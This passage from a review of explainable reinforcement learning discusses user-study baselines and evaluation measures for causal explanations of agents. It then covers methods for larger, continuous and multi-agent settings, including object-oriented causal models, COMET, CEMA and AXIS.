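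The relevant-variable explanations were also a weak baseline. They came from a 2009 method and improved scores by only 0.43 points over no explanation. The causal explanations did better, which shows that they contained something useful, but not that a causal model is the best way to provide it.

The choice of test clips probably also helped the causal groups. In four of the eight clips, participants could explain the agent's behaviour with a causal chain they had already seen, with different numbers. In the other four, they could explain it by combining chains from earlier clips, and they did slightly worse on these. The researchers chose clips that the chains could explain, so the study shows that people can apply what they learned from a chain, but not how often this would help them over a whole game.

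Participants could choose their questions, but only from two forms and only about clips the researchers had selected. This makes it hard to tell how much the answers themselves mattered. Within the causal group, people who asked more questions didn't score significantly higher (p = 0.33). That might mean that one or two answers were enough, or that the most confused people asked the most questions.

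In both studies, people took the test within an hour of first seeing the agent. The five training clips in the first study total 75 seconds of play. Someone who supervises an agent for months would learn a lot just from watching it, so explanations might add less. They might also add more, because that person would have time to notice what the explanations leave out.

Distal explanations add both a later action and a threshold from the decision tree, so the distal study can't show how much of the improvement came from the later action. A participant who remembers the threshold can use it to predict the agent's actions without knowing which action enables which.

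Wording alone can also affect how people rate an explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this by having a computer recommend moves in chess puzzles to three groups. One group got no explanations. Another got *placebic* explanations, which sound like reasons but add nothing, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations, whatever their quality, will satisfy people more than no explanation. Higher ratings for an explanation than for none are therefore weak evidence that its content helped.

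A stricter control gives people real explanations of a different case. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was, and some saw a written explanation of a different prediction. Accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, and these differences weren't significant. Confidence was slightly higher with either explanation than with none, although the increase with the wrong one narrowly missed significance. The task didn't involve an agent, but the same control would work for action influence models. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that very few studies of AI explanations include placebic ones.

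### Later studies of reinforcement learning agents

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Amal Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their influence predictors on 81 people. Participants watched an agent cross a room to a green square and predicted whether it would go up or down around an obstacle. Some of the coloured shapes in the room were dangerous to the agent, but participants didn't know which. After each person's first guess, the researchers chose which kind of shape was dangerous so that the guess was always wrong. The person then received an explanation and made two more predictions, with the same kind of shape still dangerous.

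| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential ("going up feels safer") | 18 of 21 people (86%) |
| Average expected reward for each path | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap of expected reward | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None, only the correct answer | 11 of 20 (55%) |

People predicted significantly better with experiential explanations only when compared with no explanation, so the abstract's claim that they predicted better than with other standard explanations is stronger than the evidence. People did rate experiential explanations significantly higher than heatmaps for completeness, satisfaction and understandability.

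The researchers also asked people to write down their reasoning. Of those who saw experiential explanations, 71% used the kind of information the explanations contained, compared with 21% for heatmaps and 28% for average rewards. This is evidence that people weren't just reacting to being given an explanation. But experiential explanations also identified the dangerous shapes, which was what people needed to know, so a plain label reading "blue squares are dangerous" might have worked as well.

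Two other studies have the same difficulty. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, but the treatment group also saw generated images of what the robot had expected the world to look like. The treatment group identified the cause of the failure significantly better. The extra images may have helped by letting people compare each one with its snapshot and spot the missing object. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people also predicted better with the new explanations than with a baseline. The researchers attribute this to information that the baseline lacked, about how agents depend on one another and which events are uncertain.

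Zhang and colleagues used a stronger baseline in their small study of MicroRTS, which asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later. With a causal graph of the current state, the players got all 8 questions right. Without it, they got 4 out of 8, even though they could look back at earlier states and see scores for how much each feature had contributed to a prediction. The researchers call the study exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few for firm conclusions. One player needed help reading the graph because two arrows showing a trade-off between heavy and ranged units at first looked contradictory.

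### What should a study measure?

All of these researchers used at least one task with a right answer. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such tasks should be the norm, because ratings only measure people's opinions of an explanation. They still want researchers to collect ratings to check whether people feel confident when they are right.

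In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found that explanations often don't help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants saw explanations of the agents' behaviour and had to pick each agent's goal from these four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

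| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of similar behaviour from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but it barely helped them identify the agent's goal. When they were "very confident" after reading it, they were right only 21% of the time. The expected rewards had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy, mostly because negative rewards revealed which agent was trying to lose a life. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey confusing and that it had no attention checks after the start.

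The two explanations about the agent's future did better than the two about its next action. This is mildly encouraging for distal explanations, which also describe the future, but a video contains far more information than a sentence about one later action.

Next-action prediction, the main measure in both StarCraft II studies, has limits. Gyevnar and Towers point out that people may be able to guess the action, and that knowing one action reveals little about a plan with hundreds of steps. An explanation also can't mention the next action without giving away the answer to the test. This especially affects distal explanations, since the distal action is sometimes the next one. The StarCraft II studies reduced this problem by testing people on new clips, but people could still do well by remembering which action usually followed which.

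Gyevnar and Towers suggest that people could instead predict the agent's next sub-goal, say what would have to change for it to act differently, or work with it on a task. Predicting sub-goals would suit distal explanations well, but researchers would first have to decide what the agent's sub-goals are. Teamwork avoids that problem because researchers can measure how well the team does. But good players can succeed without understanding an explanation, so the study still needs a comparison group that gets no explanation.

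Newer studies haven't settled on these measures. In *ReShap* (2026), people see a simplified policy and work out which action it would choose, then watch clips of the agent and rate how much they trust it. The first task tests whether they can read the policy in front of them, which is easier than predicting an agent from memory. *BXRL* (2026) proposes explaining an agent's recurring behaviours, but leaves open whether such explanations improve people's understanding and decisions.

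### Isolating the distal action

To measure the effect of the distal action, a study would have to keep everything else in the explanation the same. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and then trains marines. One group would get no explanation, and three groups would read the same causal explanation with a different final sentence:

| Group | Common explanation | Final sentence |
|---|---|---|
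| Filler | Depots lead to more marines, which destroy more enemy units. | This is part of how the agent plays the game. |
| Order | Same | The agent will train marines next. |
| Enabling | Same | The agent will train marines next, which this depot makes possible. |

None of the explanations would include a threshold. Comparing the filler and order groups would show how much it helps to know what comes next. Comparing the order and enabling groups would show whether it helps to know that one action makes the other possible. Filler is a better control than a false later action, which could mislead people and make the true one look more useful than it is.

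All participants would watch the same clips and read answers to the same questions. Before the study, the researchers would simulate each situation with and without the depot to check whether the depot lets the agent train more marines. Some clips would show the agent training marines after building a depot it didn't need. For those clips, the enabling group would read that the agent could have trained the same marines without the depot.

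The test would have three parts, all with new clips and no explanations:

1. **Prediction:** What will the agent do next?
2. **Blocked action:** If the agent couldn't build this depot, could it still train three more marines?
3. **Teamwork:** The participant builds alongside the agent. Halfway through, the rules change so that a different building makes room for marines, and the researchers tell the participant about the change.

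Someone who has memorised the order of actions can answer the first part. The second part requires knowing whether the depot matters, and the third requires using that knowledge when the usual order no longer works. Participants would also rate their confidence in each answer and retake the first two parts a week later with different clips.

The main comparison would be between the order and enabling groups on the blocked-action questions. The researchers should register this choice in advance, as *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends, and their analysis should account for each person answering several questions. With 175 people in each of the four groups, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Paying 700 people $8.50 each for the first session would cost about $6,000.

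If the enabling group did better only on blocked actions and teamwork, people would be learning something from the causal link that they don't learn from a forecast. If the order group did equally well on all three parts, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a useful difference, a program could just show people what the agent will do next.

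## Larger, continuous and multi-agent environments

The models described so far are all small. Madumal and colleagues' largest graph has 14 state variables, and they left continuous domains to future work. A busy road or a full game of StarCraft II has far more variables, and is also difficult to model for reasons besides size.

### Too many equations

With one equation for every combination of action and variable, as Yu and colleagues require, the StarCraft II graph needs 36. Now suppose a player commands nine marines, each with five possible orders, in a battle with 50 state variables. Each action is a set of nine orders, so there are $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ actions, and the number of equations is

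$$1{,}953{,}125 \times 50 = 97{,}656{,}250$$

Ten million recorded steps would include each action only about five times on average, which is far too few to fit its equations.

The obvious remedy is to make the order given to each marine a separate variable. (Yu and colleagues' causal world model, which also handles continuous actions, has action variables of this kind.) The graph then has 59 possible causes and 50 possible effects, or 2,950 possible arrows. A program can test that many, but doubling the number of variables makes the search take about eight times as long, because there are four times as many arrows to test and each test has to take twice as many variables into account.

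Zhang and colleagues argue that action labels also stop making sense when there are many units. In MicroRTS, both players move several units at once, so the number of enemy units may fall because of a dozen simultaneous moves, and no single action can label the arrow. For this reason, they leave out the labels and do not compare their method with an action influence model.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict an agent's next action in four environments with 4 to 14 variables. An ordinary decision tree was more accurate in the smallest, Cartpole (94.1% against 91.4%), but the graphs were more accurate in the other three, with the largest gap in a reduced version of MicroRTS (86.0% against 80.3%). They acknowledge that with hundreds of variables, it would still be difficult to find the arrows and to draw a graph that people can read.

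### Rules for a whole class of objects

Many variables in a large environment describe objects of the same kind. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2024) uses this to reduce the number of arrows a program has to test. One example is a StarCraft battle between two marines and three zerglings. Each unit has a health, a position and an action, which makes 15 variables in total. The model has to predict the next value of ten of them, so there are 150 possible arrows.

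Their model learns rules for classes instead. A *local* rule applies within each object of a class, such as an arrow from a marine's action to its own position. A *global* rule applies between objects, such as an arrow from every zergling's action to every marine's health. In this example there are 12 possible local rules and 24 possible global ones. With 20 marines and 30 zerglings, there would be 15,000 possible arrows but still 36 possible rules. The same rules would apply after some units had died.

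This works if all objects in a class follow the same rules and swapping two of them doesn't affect a third. Yu and colleagues prove that the true graph then consists entirely of such rules, as long as variables don't affect one another within a step.

The method recovered every arrow in the causal graphs of an artificial environment with 44 variables and a grid world where a mouse looks for food and avoids monsters. The best of the other methods got 99.5% of the arrows right in the first and 94.7% in the second. In a StarCraft II mini-game with 66 variables, where marines fight zerglings and exploding creatures called banelings, the method found a graph in 66 seconds, while Wang and colleagues' earlier method took 716. The mini-game's true graph is unknown, so the method's accuracy there is also unknown.

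When Yu and colleagues used the models to plan actions, most of the benefit came from the classes. In the mouse world, the average reward was 80.1 with their causal model, 77.9 with a version that kept every possible arrow, and at most 6.6 with models that had no classes. In the marines' battle, the version with every arrow did slightly better than their causal model.

They did not test the model as a source of explanations. Its rules would be easy to read, but a global rule includes an arrow from every zergling to every marine, even from zerglings on the far side of the map, so it can't identify which zergling made a marine retreat. To find out, a program could remove each zergling from a simulation in turn and check whether the outcome changes. An action influence model built on unit counts avoids this problem only because it doesn't distinguish individual units. A person still has to supply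 the objects and their classes.

### Variables from images

An agent that learns from a screen receives pixels, and nobody would understand an explanation that cited pixel 4,012. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, present a method called COMET for extracting named variables from video games. They show its results for two Atari games, Pong and Freeway. It works in four steps:

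1. A program detects the objects on the screen and records properties such as their position.
2. It searches for short formulas that link these properties to values in the game's memory. The ball's height on the screen might be a certain memory value minus 14.
3. It searches for formulas that predict how each of these memory values changes. If the next height is the current height plus some other memory value, it adds that value to the list and repeats the search.
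4. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the formulas and names the variables. It correctly identified the added value as the ball's vertical speed.

The data came from a person playing each game once, for about 8,000 steps. The memory values that COMET matched to objects agreed with a published list. The researchers checked the remaining variables by changing them in memory and watching the screen.

In Pong, the search settled on one wrong rule, a simple formula that sets the vertical speed of the opponent's paddle equal to the ball's. The two speeds nearly always match because the paddle follows the ball, but the paddle actually moves up or down depending on where the ball is. Dillies and colleagues suggest that changing the ball's speed and watching the paddle would expose the mistake, and they plan to build such interventions into the method. The same correlation misleads trained agents, which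 use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball and play worse when the paddle is hidden.

COMET needs access to the game's memory, and a robot looking at a kitchen has nothing equivalent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a trained network could convert images into variables chosen by experts. COMET also produces only a model of the game and does not explain any agent's choices.

### Traffic and feedback loops

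Cars enter and leave a stretch of road, so a graph with a fixed list of variables soon goes out of date. Drivers also affect each other. For example, one driver brakes because another cuts in, and the second then speeds up because the first has braked.

Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, build a causal model out of modules. Each car has a planner that sets goals, a controller that turns them into steering and acceleration, and a set of equations for the physical vehicle. A program can connect a car's modules to the rest of the model when the car arrives and disconnect them when it leaves. Howard and Kunze prove that a model can remain valid through these changes for all the time steps observed so far, though using it to predict the future is as risky as any other extrapolation.

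They deal with loops by letting a variable depend on values from the previous time step. To get those values, the program turns a clock back one step, evaluates the same equations and returns to the current step. It doesn't copy the whole graph for every step, so the graph stays the same size however long the recording is. Their recordings use 40-millisecond steps, and people take about 220 milliseconds to react, so two drivers can't influence each other's decisions within a single step.

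Giving each variable a time step removes the loops from the graph, but the explanations can still become very long. Suppose workers and minerals each affect the next value of both. There are then $2^{k-1}$ causal paths from the current workers to the minerals $k$ steps later. After ten steps there are 512, and a program that lists every path would be useless. Zhang and colleagues leave the loops in their graphs, which keeps the graphs small but can confuse people, as it did one player in their study.

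Howard and Kunze demonstrated their model on one artificial crash. They took recordings of real cars on German highways and changed one car's actions so that it merged into a lane after another car had begun braking there, and the two collided. In the simulation, there was no crash if the merging car didn't merge, but if the braking car didn't brake, it hit a third car, so Howard and Kunze concluded that the merging car was more to blame. This one example shows that the calculation works, but not how often it assigns blame correctly.

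Unlike an action influence model, this model includes the agents' planners, so it can trace a crash back to a decision. However, it is much more detailed, and engineers have to design it from their knowledge of vehicles and control systems. It also explains which decision caused an outcome rather than why an agent preferred one action to another.

### When the average never happens

A regression predicts an average, which can mislead when luck matters. Suppose an agent can attack now, with an even chance of destroying ten enemy units or none, or wait for reinforcements and then destroy exactly four. The equations predict five destroyed units for attacking now and four for waiting. If the agent attacks, the program will cite five destroyed units, an outcome that cannot occur. And if destroying four units is enough to win the game, the averages favour attacking even though it wins only half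 the time and waiting always wins.

A model that predicts a mean and a variance is slightly more informative, but the listener still can't infer from a mean of five and a wide spread that the result will be either ten or zero. The explanation needs to include the probabilities of the outcomes that matter, such as winning.

*Robot Pouring* (2025) applies this idea to a robot that sometimes spills what it pours. The paper uses simulated pours to learn a causal graph and trains neural networks to estimate the probabilities. It then calculates how probable it is that a particular setting of the robot's action caused a spill, and rates alternative settings from bad to good. Showing these ratings to a human operator in augmented reality is only a proposal. The method explains a failure and recommends a correction, whereas an action influence model explains a choice.

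The graph may also be uncertain. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) estimates a distribution over causal graphs for a robot's movements, so each arrow has a probability. This made the robot's planning more robust to problems such as missing sensor data. The paper is about planning, not explanation, but a program that answers questions could use the same probabilities, for example by stating an arrow with 95% probability as a fact and adding a warning to one with 55%.

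Explaining an agent's decisions is harder still when the agent sees only part of the situation or when events occur that its model did not capture. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, lists both problems among the field's open questions.

### CEMA: simulating the other drivers

If a car had stayed in its lane, the driver behind might have braked, so a program can't explain the lane change by varying only that car's action and keeping everyone else's the same.

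Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue against using a fixed causal graph in such cases. It would be hard to include every influence and keep the graph readable, it could grow too large to use, and it might need frequent recalculation as the traffic changed. Their system, CEMA, needs only a model that can simulate what all the agents might do next. It has three steps:

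1. It returns to a moment before the action in question.
2. It simulates 100 possible futures. The other cars may have different goals in each, so the agent takes the action in some futures and not in others.
3. It compares the futures that contain the action with those that don't.

The comparison gives two kinds of answer. To find the agent's purpose, CEMA takes each part of the reward, such as travel time or collisions, and calculates

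$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}[r_c \mid \text{action}] - \mathbb{E}[r_c \mid \text{no action}]$$

where $r_c$ is the reward of type $c$. The part with the largest difference is the main purpose. To find out which other cars mattered, CEMA describes their behaviour with yes-or-no features, such as "slower than us" or "stops". It then fits a logistic regression that predicts from these features whether the agent takes the action, and the features with the largest weights count as the causes.

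In one scenario, a car cuts in front of the agent and slows down, and the agent plans to change lanes. When asked why, CEMA answers that this will shorten the time to its goal. When asked why that is so, it answers that the other car will be slower, and then that it will slow down and turn right.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated driving scenarios. The causes it identified matched expert explanations from an earlier paper on the agent's planner, though the two papers share authors. When the researchers raised the number of vehicles in the first scenario to 20, there were 180 features, most of them irrelevant, and CEMA still picked out the same main causes. However, the scenarios were short, and the researchers discarded anything more than five seconds from the present.

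The CEMA paper also reports two surveys. In the first, 54 people wrote their own explanations of the agent's driving. In the second, 200 people rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, which was not a significant difference. When the survey didn't reveal which explanations came from CEMA, the human ones scored 0.22 points lower, which was significant. People who had already rated the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more, but they had read both kinds, so the survey can't show that CEMA's were responsible. Neither survey tested whether people could predict what the car would do.

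CEMA's large advantage over an action influence model is that its simulations use the agent's own planner, so its explanations depend on how the agent makes decisions. But CEMA has no causal graph, so nobody can inspect its causal assumptions in advance, and its answers rank separate causes instead of following a chain from the action to the reward. It also needs a good simulation of everyone on the road and a hand-picked list of features.

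Relying on correlations between simulated futures can also cause mistakes. Suppose car 2 follows car 1 and brakes whenever car 1 does, but the agent changes lanes only because of car 1. Both cars brake in the same futures, so the regression can't separate their effects. Removing car 2 from the simulation would show which car caused the lane change. The regression has the same problem in the small game when the agent always builds two barracks for every depot.

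### AXIS: a language model that runs experiments

AXIS, the method introduced in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), can carry out that kind of experiment. It gives a language model four commands for a driving simulator: add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently from a chosen moment onward, or look up what one was doing. The language model reads a description of the scene, chooses a command, receives the result as text and drafts an explanation. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds, though most of the models tested usually stopped sooner.

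For one lane change, the language model DeepSeek-R1 reported two experiments. The agent stayed in its lane when car 1 didn't merge, and it had no need to change lanes when car 1 was absent. These experiments are much better evidence of car 1's effect on the agent than a correlation would be.

The researchers used ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Two had a driver who behaved irrationally, and three had a vehicle hidden from view. They compared explanations from AXIS with those that the same language models wrote without a simulator. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5. It rated correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's explanation, then used each explanation to choose the agent's goal and its next action from four options. In each cell, the first number is for the language model alone and the second is with AXIS:

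| Language model | Correctness (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation at all, the judge predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time.

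Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. The researchers scored the explanations from all the rounds and reported the best one for each question, while a language model without the simulator had no rounds to choose from. Someone using AXIS in a car wouldn't have an expert's explanation to help them pick the best round. The percentages are consistent with only 22 questions per model, in which case GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% means three more correct answers. Next-action prediction got worse for three of the five models.

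No people took part in the evaluation. The judge's overall preference ratings fell for three models, apparently because the explanations lacked exact times and distances, which Gyevnár and colleagues think people might find superfluous. They plan a study with human participants.

Unlike an action influence model, AXIS needs no graph or equations and can respond to questions in ordinary language. But its answers depend on which experiments the language model chooses and how well it summarises them. Llama 3.3, for example, sometimes removed an irrelevant vehicle late in the process and then based its whole explanation on that result. Newer language models would probably choose better experiments, but people still couldn't check the causal assumptions before asking a question, as they can with a graph. It is also unclear how well AXIS would work with dozens of agents.

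### Robots, roads, networks and medicine

Researchers have tested the versions of the action influence model described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* in games and simulated control tasks. No one appears to have deployed an action influence model, or published a test of one on a physical robot, a self-driving car, a computer network or a medical treatment system. There also seem to be no tests on agents with hundreds of variables or agents built from large language models, even in work from 2025 and 2026.

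The closest work is in robotics and uses related methods. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) describes earlier work in which a robot used a causal Bayesian network, a causal graph with probabilities, to explain why an action had failed, predict whether an action would succeed and choose a correction. The researchers transferred the network from simulation to real hardware, but the method explains failures rather than the choices of a reinforcement learning agent.

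Such work is still uncommon. The same paper calls the use of causal reasoning in robotics uneven, and *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review that first appeared in 2024, reports that robotics researchers have only begun to treat causality as essential. In driving, CEMA and AXIS ran entirely in simulation. Howard and Kunze altered recorded traffic, and they report that structural causal models remain rare in autonomous vehicles.

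Reinforcement learning can control network congestion and the quality of video streams, but operators often hesitate to use it outside the laboratory because they can't interpret it. An action influence model might help, since engineers already have names for most of the variables, but nobody seems to have tried one. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) uses insulin doses to illustrate why people might want to know what a different action would have done. The method it describes generates counterfactual explanations for continuous actions without an action influence model.

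A robot arm with a dozen named variables would probably be the easiest first test outside a simulator. As the paper on corridor navigation points out, a robot can follow an instruction to act differently, so experiments that would be expensive in other fields are routine for it. Researchers could have the arm take the action asked about in a "why not?" question and compare the result with the model's prediction.
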